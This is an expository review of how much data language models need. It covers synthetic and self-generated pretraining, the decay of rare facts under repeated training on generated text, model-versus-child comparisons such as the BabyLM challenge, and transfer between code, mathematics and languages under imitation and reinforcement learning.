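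Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values before the text stage to find out which ones were responsible for the benefit. Resetting the attention layers, which let a transformer use information from earlier tokens, did the most harm. Keeping the other main layers from the first stage made results on web text slightly worse than resetting them. The network trained on grids also had 22 times as many attention components that look for earlier occurrences of the current token as a network with random parameters.

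*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* repeated one of these experiments and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. It then reduced the standard deviation of the embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. That alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent, and the grids no longer gave any advantage. Part of the reported benefit may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values. In earlier evidence for such an effect, *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) found that copying only the overall statistics of a synthetically trained model's parameters closed 39 percent of the gap between no pretraining and pretraining on text. But Lee and colleagues had tested one set of starting values based on such statistics, and the grids still did better.

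*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* also gave each method the same total compute and used 1 to 10 percent of it for the first stage. With only 100 million tokens of text, using all the compute for repeated passes over the text worked better than using any of it on grids or brackets. The synthetic stages also gave no advantage when text was plentiful, or when a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. They did help when added to training on 50 or 100 million tokens of text without counting the extra compute, but this advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

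Lee and colleagues also reported that the grids worked better as a first training stage than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. For the web-text model, they restarted the optimizer between the two stages, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found to be harmful when both stages use natural text. This may have made the grids look better by comparison.

Models also quickly lost their ability to predict the synthetic sequences once training on text began. Keeping synthetic sequences at 5 percent of every batch prevented this but did not clearly improve language prediction. These results don't rule out a benefit at larger scale, since the study's largest models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the gains Lee and colleagues found were larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1.6 billion.

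Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tried piano music, protein sequences, artificial grammars and simpler automata as a first stage of training. The best of these let small models reach the same loss as ordinary training with about 60 percent of the tokens. But scores on language tests did not consistently improve, and a first stage on English Wikipedia lowered the loss much more.

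### Sequences a model generates for itself

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), is a study from Tel Aviv University and Stanford. According to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), its model improved using only data the system generated itself.

Two small transformers start with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, trains to predict the bytes these programs output. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write programs that are useful to the learner.

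The hard part is measuring usefulness. A reward for sequences that are hard to predict would favour random noise, which teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward sequences that would move the learner's parameters along the line they have already been following:

reward = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the sequence, θ_now is its current parameters, and θ_half is its parameters halfway through the training so far. P scales each parameter's change by the optimizer's current step size. The reward is small if the learner has already mastered a sequence, because g is close to zero. It is also small if the sequence is noise, because g should be mostly unrelated to the direction of earlier learning.

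The learner never trained on real data, yet its predictions of text, images, music and speech improved with compute along a power law. Programs chosen at random were far less useful. Among 164 million of them, the team found simple arithmetic sequences but no geometric or Fibonacci sequences. The generator had produced both by its 512th round. Artificial grammars prepared models better than self-play for text and code, but self-play was better for images, music and speech. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

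To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information specific to a particular world or dataset, such as names, dates and English vocabulary. D_u is the amount of general structure, such as repetition and nesting, that helps with many kinds of data. Self-play increases only D_u, so it doesn't reduce the loss due to missing facts. The exponents were similar to those for training directly on real data. The team takes this as tentative evidence that general structure accounts for much of the benefit of more text, but the support is weak because the models were so small.

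Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a larger model, with 300 million parameters, on 150 billion tokens from randomly generated systems, using a new system for each sequence. They then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages without changing its parameters. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the level of a uniform guess, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. Everything it had learned about English came from that prompt, which is about as long as two novels. Real language did influence the model somewhat indirectly, because the researchers chose the settings of the random systems by how well training on those systems transferred to real language.

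### Repeated training on generated text

Generated text can also lose information that the original corpus contained. Suppose a corpus of a million documents mentions a fact once, and a model that has learned the corpus perfectly writes a million new documents. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the fact, so the chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on the new documents, it cannot recover a fact missing from them. If every later model also trains only on the previous model's output, the chance that the fact has disappeared after t + 1 rounds is q(t + 1) = e^(q(t) − 1), with q(0) = 0.

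| Rounds | Chance that the fact has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

A fact with 100 mentions would almost certainly survive all ten rounds, so rare material disappears first. Real models would probably lose rare facts faster, because they often fail to learn facts that appear only a few times in their training data. Generating only the most probable continuations would speed up the loss further.

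This happens because each round of text replaces the one before. If developers keep the original documents in every round, the fact stays in the training data, although its share may shrink. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining keeps real text in the mix. In the smaller experiment, real text made up 62.5 percent of the training tokens, and every synthetic document started from a real one. Near-duplicates made up 0.8 percent of the synthetic documents and 0.7 percent of the real ones. But this was a single round, and a second synthesizer trained on its output would also learn from the factual errors in it.

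An outside check can remove some errors before they spread. In self-play, a computer runs each program, so the output always follows the program's rule. The system keeps variety by reusing and altering earlier programs. Developers can also test generated code or check the answer to a calculation, but they can't automatically check most statements about history or people.

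## The comparison with human learners

Even with the thirteenfold reduction in text reported for q0, models need far more text than people do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 12, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is about 250,000 times larger. The exact ratio depends on whose words we count. Whether the gap means that people learn by a better method depends on what they know before they start and on what people and models can each do at the end.

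### How many words people hear

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording samples of their days and extrapolating. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that the speech around a child amounts to as much as about a million words a month, or about 100,000 where children hear little language. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which includes overheard speech.

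| Person | Words so far | Estimate from | Words in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old, little speech | 6 million | Frank | 4.1 million |
| 5-year-old, much speech | 60 million | Frank | 410,000 |
| 12-year-old, low estimate | 24 million | Warstadt and colleagues | 1.0 million |
| 12-year-old, high estimate | 84 million | Warstadt and colleagues | 290,000 |
| 20-year-old, little speech, no reading | 30 million | Frank | 830,000 |
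| 20-year-old, much speech and reading | 400 million | Frank | 62,000 |

The last column assumes four tokens to three words, which turns 33 trillion tokens into about 25 trillion words.

The gap is ten-thousand-fold between a well-read adult and a small corpus, such as the 5 trillion tokens of the smallest K2-Horizon model. The website of BabyLM, the challenge described below, gives "well over 10000", but for a 13-year-old and Chinchilla, a model from 2022. The gap is a hundred-thousand-fold between an adult who has heard a million words a month and never reads and DeepSeek's corpus. With the same corpus and the low estimate for a 12-year-old, the gap is a million-fold.

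In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the amount of text used to train frontier models with the number of words an adult has encountered, and calls the difference "close to a million fold". He assumes 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. He rounds this to 200 million tokens and compares it with training corpora of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for 100 trillion. A ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens, six times the largest corpus that any developer in the first section's table reports, or about 280 trillion if his words are properly converted to tokens. A million is therefore in the upper part of his own range. His argument doesn't depend on that figure, because even 50,000 is far more than the factor by which a larger model could reduce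 the data needed under the Chinchilla formula.

These ratios compare only inputs. A frontier corpus covers dozens of languages, program code and most academic subjects, and a model trained on it can answer questions about all of them, which a 12-year-old can't. To compare efficiency, we need to know how much text a model needs to learn to do what a child can do.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run an annual competition in which entrants train language models on no more words than a child might encounter. The main track allows 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round, about 56 percent of the supplied text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent was written for children or suitable for them. Only 5 percent was speech addressed to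 children, because transcripts of it are scarce.

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. GLUE tests meaning, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Warstadt and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | Preference for grammatical rules |
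|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, winner | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| ELC-BERT, winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| OPT-125M, best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |

For the last column, the organisers fine-tuned each model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether a sentence contains "the". They then checked which rule the model had adopted. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one.

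ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar with about 15,000 times less text, and the best entry scored within about 3 points of people. Llama 2 did better on GLUE even though it had only examples in its prompt, while ELC-BERT was fine-tuned for each task, so those scores are harder to compare. The organisers also dropped test items containing words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, so the tests contained no unfamiliar words.

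The winner, ELC-BERT, was also trained on the same text far more times than any child hears the same conversation. It made over 450 passes through the 100-million-word dataset and over 2,000 through the 10-million-word one. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a follow-up experiment in which most of the benefit came in the first 20 passes. They conclude that models can learn robust grammar from as many words as a child hears, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

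GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge. Entries that used more training compute tended to score higher that year, so the organisers have since limited entries to about ten passes over the training data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under this limit, a diffusion model won the 100-million-word track with an average of 58.4 on language tasks, but GPT-BERT, which the organisers retrained as a baseline, scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner learned to hide the tokens it found hardest to predict and scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best baseline.

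That round added prizes for resembling people, judged by how well a model predicts reading times, the ages at which children learn words, and the endings people give to invented words. CLASS-IT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, won in the larger track with a score of 20.4, although GPT-BERT scored 26.5. MoEP, which divides its work among specialised sub-networks, won in the smaller track with 31.5, well above the best baseline's 19.8.

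Grammar is the part of language where small models come closest to people. Every model in 2025 scored below 60 percent on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world on which guessing scores 50 percent. The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, but found that in-context learning doesn't develop reliably from so little text. One paper at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation. Frank makes a similar comparison, noting that a child who has heard unusually little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

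### Child-like lessons and pictures

Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams used a curriculum, which orders the training text from easy to hard by sentence length, word frequency or some other measure. Most saw no consistent improvement, and one team that systematically tested many orderings found few gains. Curricula were the most popular approach again in 2025, but the best results came from changes to the network or the training objective.

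Adding images has not helped much either. No entry beat the organisers' image-and-text models in 2024, and the single entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 on the text tests, against 31.1 for the better baseline. These results are only weak evidence that images are useless to a learner, because few teams tried using them, and a workshop paper whose models did beat the baselines argued that the ready-made image data supplied by the challenge limited performance.

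For the 2026 round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues merged the image track into the main ones and added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). They also removed toxic material from the supplied text, after an analysis found that the text contained more of it than the corpora of some larger models. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists a common-sense reasoning test among the tasks, announced shortly before the deadline. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), an entry in the 100-million-word track had the best score on the English grammar test, 80.75 percent, as of 6 May, five months before the workshop's scheduled date.

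### Evolution as earlier training

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a model starts from random parameters. According to Frank, this advantage might be innate knowledge of objects, agents and events, or brain wiring that lets infants acquire such knowledge quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in an interview that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If so, part of a model's corpus provides what evolution gave the child, and comparing the corpus with only the words a child hears makes the model seem a less efficient learner than it is.

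Patel objects that the genome is too small to store a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per pair. Frontier models take up terabytes. The brain has something like 150 trillion synapses, too many for the genome to specify the strength of each one.

The genome is too small to hold the brain's parameters, but it could hold a prior, which can be much smaller than the network it shapes. A child's 100 million words contain only about 0.7 billion bits at 5 bits per token, which is roughly the loss of a good small model. Even a tenth of the genome would be a lot of information compared with that. How much of the genome shapes learning is unknown, since only 1 to 2 percent of it codes for proteins and genes also have to build the rest of the body. The genome can't include the vocabulary of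 English, which every child has to learn.

Patel thinks evolution supplied something like the settings and objectives of the learning process. Innate drives such as curiosity could be part of this, since they steer a child towards experiences worth learning from. Attempts to give language models a compact general prior, such as the cellular grids in the previous section, have so far only slightly reduced the amount of text the models need. This doesn't show that a better prior is impossible, because evolution had far longer to search for one.

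### Sensory experience

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, while a text-only model can learn what a kettle is only from the text around the word. If sensory input counts as training data, the data gap between children and models could shrink or even reverse.

An essay on LessWrong estimates that a person takes in 2.4 × 10^15 bits of visual information by the age of 12. That is about 15 times the information in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each. The estimate assumes that each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bits per second. After allowing for the overlap between the eyes, the two together send 12 million bits per second, over 200 million waking seconds.

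Patel counts the same kind of experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still hundreds of times less than a frontier corpus. The two estimates differ because they use very different token counts for a second of sight. A total of 100 billion tokens is about 260 per waking second, while the essay's figure for the eyes is equivalent to 3 million tokens per second. Much of what the eye sends is redundant, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, and nobody has measured how much remains without that redundancy.

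People who lack a sense provide better evidence than either estimate. Byrnes thinks over 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he hadn't checked the figure. But deafblind people and people born blind are about as capable as others, except where a missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet develop normal general intelligence.

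This is strong evidence that people's efficiency doesn't come from the amount of visual data they take in. It is weaker evidence against the idea that this efficiency comes from grounding words in experience, because a blind child still handles objects, moves about and hears people talk about what is happening. Patel's argument about deaf people also needs a count of the signs they see, which he doesn't give. Byrnes points out that many frontier models also train on images, so anyone who counts a child's visual data should count the models' too.

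### Active and social learning

Children learn language through interaction. Adults simplify their speech, talk about what the child is looking at, and answer questions. Children can also seek out what they don't know and get corrections for their own mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining processes whatever text comes next. Frank considers this difference a possible cause of the gap in how much data they need, and suggests that training on human feedback explains why systems such as ChatGPT respond well in conversation.

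BabyLM tested a version of the idea in 2025 with a track that let entrants' models learn from a larger teacher model. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and a Llama model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made well-scored continuations more likely. The entry averaged 37.6, barely above the 37.3 of the organisers' interactive baseline. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry in that track beat the entries that learned from text alone. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports a negative result for both dialogue data and reinforcement learning inspired by child development.

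A language model that grades stories is a poor imitation of a parent, so these results count more against particular training methods than against the explanation itself. Evidence from children is a more serious objection to the explanation. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech adults address to children varies by a factor of 10 or more between cultures and social groups, and that children in all of them learn to talk. Tailored speech may speed up learning, but children evidently don't need much of it.

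### Brain size

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain, with 150 trillion synapses, is about 15 times the rumoured size of the largest frontier models. The LessWrong essay argues that evolution and AI developers faced opposite constraints. A lifetime limits how much a person can experience, so evolution favoured a huge network that learns as much as possible from each event. Developers have had plenty of text but limited compute, so they train smaller networks on more text.

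The scaling law suggests that size alone is far from enough. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a network of 150 trillion parameters trained once on a child's 100 million words would have a loss of about 4.05, compared with 2.53 for a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Nearly all of the larger network's avoidable loss comes from the data term, which extra parameters don't reduce. Repeating the text with strong weight decay would help, but the methods tested so far reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten, far less than a factor of tens of thousands.

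This calculation applies the formula far beyond the evidence for it, because the imaginary network has about a million parameters per token and no experiment comes near that ratio. It is also uncertain how many parameters a synapse is worth. In one study that the essay cites, an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, so a synapse might be worth more than one parameter. But much of the neuron's complexity may not help it learn.

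Byrnes grants that the brain-size account is coherent but rejects it, arguing that brains keep learning throughout life and that their circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If he is right, a transformer the size of a brain would still learn differently from a brain.

### Taking familiar cues away

An experiment with a video game shows how much people depend on what they already know. Dubey and colleagues (2018), whose work the LessWrong essay summarises, built a simple platform game and made versions without its familiar features. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, and covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use. In other versions, they made things with the same function look different, or rotated the game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

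Most of these changes slowed players down considerably. When the researchers masked all the main visual cues about objects at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising sequences of moves. Most of the changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning agent tested on a smaller related game, because it didn't rely on prior knowledge, such as that ladders are for climbing. The agent did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

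People lost most of their speed once the game stopped resembling the world they knew. Much of their apparent efficiency at new games therefore comes from prior knowledge, and comparing them with an agent that starts from random parameters partly measures that head start. The experiment doesn't show where the knowledge came from. The expectation that things fall might be innate, but people have to learn that a key opens a door. Players also kept some of their priors, since they could still see, navigate and reason about cause and effect. Their remaining ability could come from those priors, a better learning method, or both.

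### The gap that remains after pretraining

Prior knowledge is a good partial explanation for the from-scratch gap, since a child starts with an evolved brain and several senses while a model starts with random parameters. It explains marginal sample efficiency less well, because a pretrained model also has prior knowledge when it starts on a new skill. Patel argues that pretraining has by then made up for whatever evolution contributed, so the model's need for large amounts of expert data requires another explanation.

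His examples vary in strength. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, and a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 earlier years count as training, he says, the teenager has used at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo or Tesla. Sixteen years of waking life come to about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as much as the teenager's total. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles on public roads are only about 70 times as much, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

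Another reason driving is a poor test of learning methods is that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has room for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. If the argument from size is right, a network this small would need far more practice than a person, whatever method trained it.

Byrnes's argument accounts for the experience people have before they learn to drive. If a general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, building a self-driving car that way would be much easier than what companies actually do. He infers that no known algorithm can do this. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing but disputes the inference, since such a system might be too big for a car. The author gives a 60 percent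 chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

Learning a new programming language would be a cleaner test than learning to drive, because a pretrained model has already read an enormous amount of code. If it still needed far more practice than a programmer, a lack of background knowledge would be a poor explanation. But Patel's evidence is the number of experts that AI developers hire, which doesn't show how few would have been enough. So the marginal gap is the better argument for a missing learning method, but its size is much less certain than that of the from-scratch gap.

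### What a fair comparison would need

A fair from-scratch comparison would give a model the sights and sounds that one child receives, limit how often it could replay them, and test both on the same tasks at the same ages. Wilcox and colleagues note that existing recordings from children's viewpoint cover several orders of magnitude less than a child experiences. BabyLM matches the number of words a child receives and, since 2025, limits repetition. But its text is already divided into words, which a child has to pick out of continuous sound, and most of it comes without the scene in which the words were spoken.

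The tests would also have to match. Frank points out that researchers usually give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He mentions two attempts at tests for both models and children, one of word learning and one of infants' intuitions about other people. These address what to measure, but they don't give a model a child's experience.

The marginal comparison would be much easier to run. Researchers could invent a small programming language, teach it to experienced programmers and a pretrained model with the same manual and exercises, and test both after every few exercises. They could train one copy of the model on the material and give it to another in the prompt, to measure the two ways of learning separately. Both the programmers and the model would start with a relevant education, so the result would compare how many exercises each needed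 instead of how much each had learned from over a lifetime. Neither Patel nor the LessWrong essay cites such an experiment, although their disagreement depends on the result.

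## What carries over from one domain to another

A pretrained model may need only a few examples of a new skill if much of what it learned earlier carries over. Otherwise, developers have to collect data for every subject separately.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

To measure transfer, researchers train one model on a source domain and then on the target domain, and a second model of the same size on the target alone. They then compare the two models' losses on held-out target text. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues expressed the difference in loss as the amount of extra target text the second model would have needed to match the first.

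They pretrained transformers on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python programs. When Python was scarce, the results fitted

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the extra Python that pretraining was worth. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, gives

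D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 470 times the Python the model had. In Hernandez and colleagues' chart, the figure for this case is about 1,000 times, so the formula is accurate to within roughly a factor of two here. The multiplier falls to about 70 with ten times as much Python and rises to about 1,100 with ten times as many parameters.

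They also tried pretraining on half text and half code in programming languages other than Python. With this mix, the formula gives a multiplier of about 1,800, which is only four times the multiplier for text alone, even though Java is much more like Python than English is.

The pretraining text may have contained some unnoticed Python, so the researchers checked for that. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3 percent of their text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding the same amount again would have doubled the effective total. Instead, the total grew by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that most of the benefit was transfer.

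Pretraining can also hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models performed worse than models trained on Python from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state that fine-tuning can't fully undo. They had not optimized the fine-tuning settings, so better settings might avoid the problem.

A newer law, in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), gives the loss after both stages as

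L = (G + A/p^α)/f^β + E

where p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G, the transfer gap, is the part that no amount of pretraining removes. Setting this loss equal to that of a model without pretraining gives the data multiplier:

((G + A)/(G + A/p^α))^(1/β)

This multiplier doesn't shrink as target data grows, but it has a ceiling. For example, if unlimited pretraining removed three-quarters of the avoidable loss and β were 0.3, pretraining could multiply the effective target data by at most about 100. Neither law can represent ossification, because in both, pretraining always helps.

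### From program code to reasoning

Many developers believe that training on code improves reasoning in general. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. Reasoning in ordinary language was best with 25 percent code, 3.4 percent better than with none. Scores on world knowledge fell by 3.4 percent at that share and by 31 percent when three-quarters of the data was code. The order of training mattered more for reasoning. A model trained on code and then mostly on text did 8.8 percent better than one trained only on text for the same total number of tokens.

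In these experiments every token of code replaces a token of text, so a loss of world knowledge is to be expected. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) covers two sets of models, one in which code replaces some of the text and the total stays at 132 billion tokens, and another in which code is added to 132 billion tokens of text.

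Code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical formulas in both sets. It hurt performance on tasks that depend on language itself, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, and on some tests of general knowledge. This happened even when the models had lost no text, so missing text can't fully explain the harm. Across a broad collection of tasks, more code improved performance on the tasks that benefited most and widened the spread of effects, but the average change was not statistically significant.

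A larger study found that training on code can make a model worse at mathematics. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026) built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanation. They then replaced only the standalone programs with more of everything else. The model trained with the programs scored 14 percent lower on mathematics than the one trained without them. It scored 23 percent lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the two models scored about the same on the easier GSM8K.

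But "everything else" included mathematics, so the model without code saw more mathematical text, which could explain part of its advantage. The result shows that standalone code is less useful for mathematics than the mixture that replaced it, but not that adding code to a fixed amount of mathematical text would hurt performance in mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to mixed material, since Aryabumi's team counted web formats such as Markdown and HTML as code. Aryabumi's results give this some support. Replacing 15 percent of a pure-code corpus with discussions, notebooks and question-and-answer pages improved reasoning by 6.3 percent, though almost any English would probably help a model that had otherwise seen only code.

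Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise code, then used it to select mathematical texts with a similarly explicit, step-by-step layout. Including more of these texts within the same mathematics budget raised mathematics scores by 18 percent on average, although GSM8K scores fell by 6 percent. Programming scores fell by about 1 percent. The benefit that carries over seems to come from worked reasoning with visible steps, which some code-related pages contain but most program files don't.

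A model's loss is a poor guide to which data sources will transfer to other tasks. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 percent of the pretraining data and found that only 14 of 27 tasks responded detectably to more of their own data. The sources easiest to learn from were not the ones that helped most with code. An automatic scheduler that chose data by its loss soon cut the source most relevant to code to below 5 percent, and the resulting model did worse than three models trained on fixed mixtures.

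### From one language to another

Languages share subject matter, and often vocabulary and grammar, so training on one can help a model predict another. But the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so performance can fall as languages are added. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on each of 38 languages helps or interferes with learning each of the others. It scored the two directions of each pair separately, since a language with little text may gain more from English than English gains from it. The study also fitted a law for how much the model and corpus must grow to cover more languages without the model getting worse at the existing ones.

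Benefits from different languages overlap, which makes them hard to add up. Suppose adding French to a German corpus lowers the loss on German by 0.06, but only by 0.02 if the corpus already contains English. The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, averages these reductions over the possible orders of adding the languages, which gives 0.04 for French. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) combines such values into a single measure of how much a mixture helps a target language. In models with 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters, this measure predicted the loss well on mixtures left out of the fit.

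These laws predict a model's average loss on text, so they don't show that the model can answer a question in Korean about something it read only in English.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Developers often use mathematics problems for reinforcement learning because the answers are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether the gains carry over to other domains. They trained two kinds of model on the same problems, both starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One kind learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, while the other made its own attempts and was rewarded for correct answers.

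| Average score on four tests each | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, factual accuracy) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both helped with other kinds of reasoning, but imitation badly damaged abilities other than reasoning. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on text it already produces, while imitation trains it on another model's text. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and next-token probabilities much less than imitation did.

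Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some of the failures of imitation training come from stopping too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 long worked solutions in mathematics. After one epoch they saw the familiar pattern of better mathematics and weak or negative effects elsewhere. Over eight epochs, most scores outside mathematics fell and then rose above their starting point. Accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on a graduate-level science test and from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a coding test.

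With the same number of training steps, the model scored higher on the science test after training on 2,500 solutions eight times each (59.9 percent) than on 20,000 solutions once (46.8 percent). Even training on solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the score to 53.0 percent. The game contains no science, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails. Training on poorer solutions lowered the score to 38.4 percent, and weaker base models tended to copy the length of the solutions without the improvement.

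Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identify another way in which the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation is unfair. In reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, while in imitation it usually trains on one correct solution. With one solution per problem, imitation carried over less well to general reasoning than reinforcement learning did. It did equally well when trained on about 138,000 attempts, the same number used in reinforcement learning, even though many had wrong answers. Larger sets also covered more of the rarely used solution methods, which helped on tests outside mathematics.

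The best imitation result was better than reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of its training examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that imitation can transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, which is useful for developers, but not that imitation could have done as well without it.

Some of this apparent transfer may come from abilities the model already had but did not show on the tests. In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Three of the tests supplied about 8 of those 10 points. One was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, on which the base model scored 9.2 percent and the trained model 45.7 percent. The base model could already solve 89 percent of the GSM8K problems,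 so its MMLU-Pro score, which was no better than guessing, probably means that it failed to give answers in the expected form. The same explanation may apply to Huan and colleagues' study, where a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains on checkable tasks were largely in place after training on 1,000 prompts, which also fits the idea that training brings out skills from pretraining.

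How far the gains carry depends on the pair of subjects:

- *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or both. Scores rose by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but fell by 0.3 on subjects that depend mainly on knowledge. Training on those subjects did help with mathematics and code.
- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for twelve pairs of domains. Nine improved on the base model. The largest gain, 25.9 points, was from mathematics to general reasoning. Training on database queries lowered the figure for mathematics by 4.0 points.
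- In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse.
- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples in mathematics. Improvement on standard reasoning tests came with the reinforcement stage and not with the imitation stage before it.

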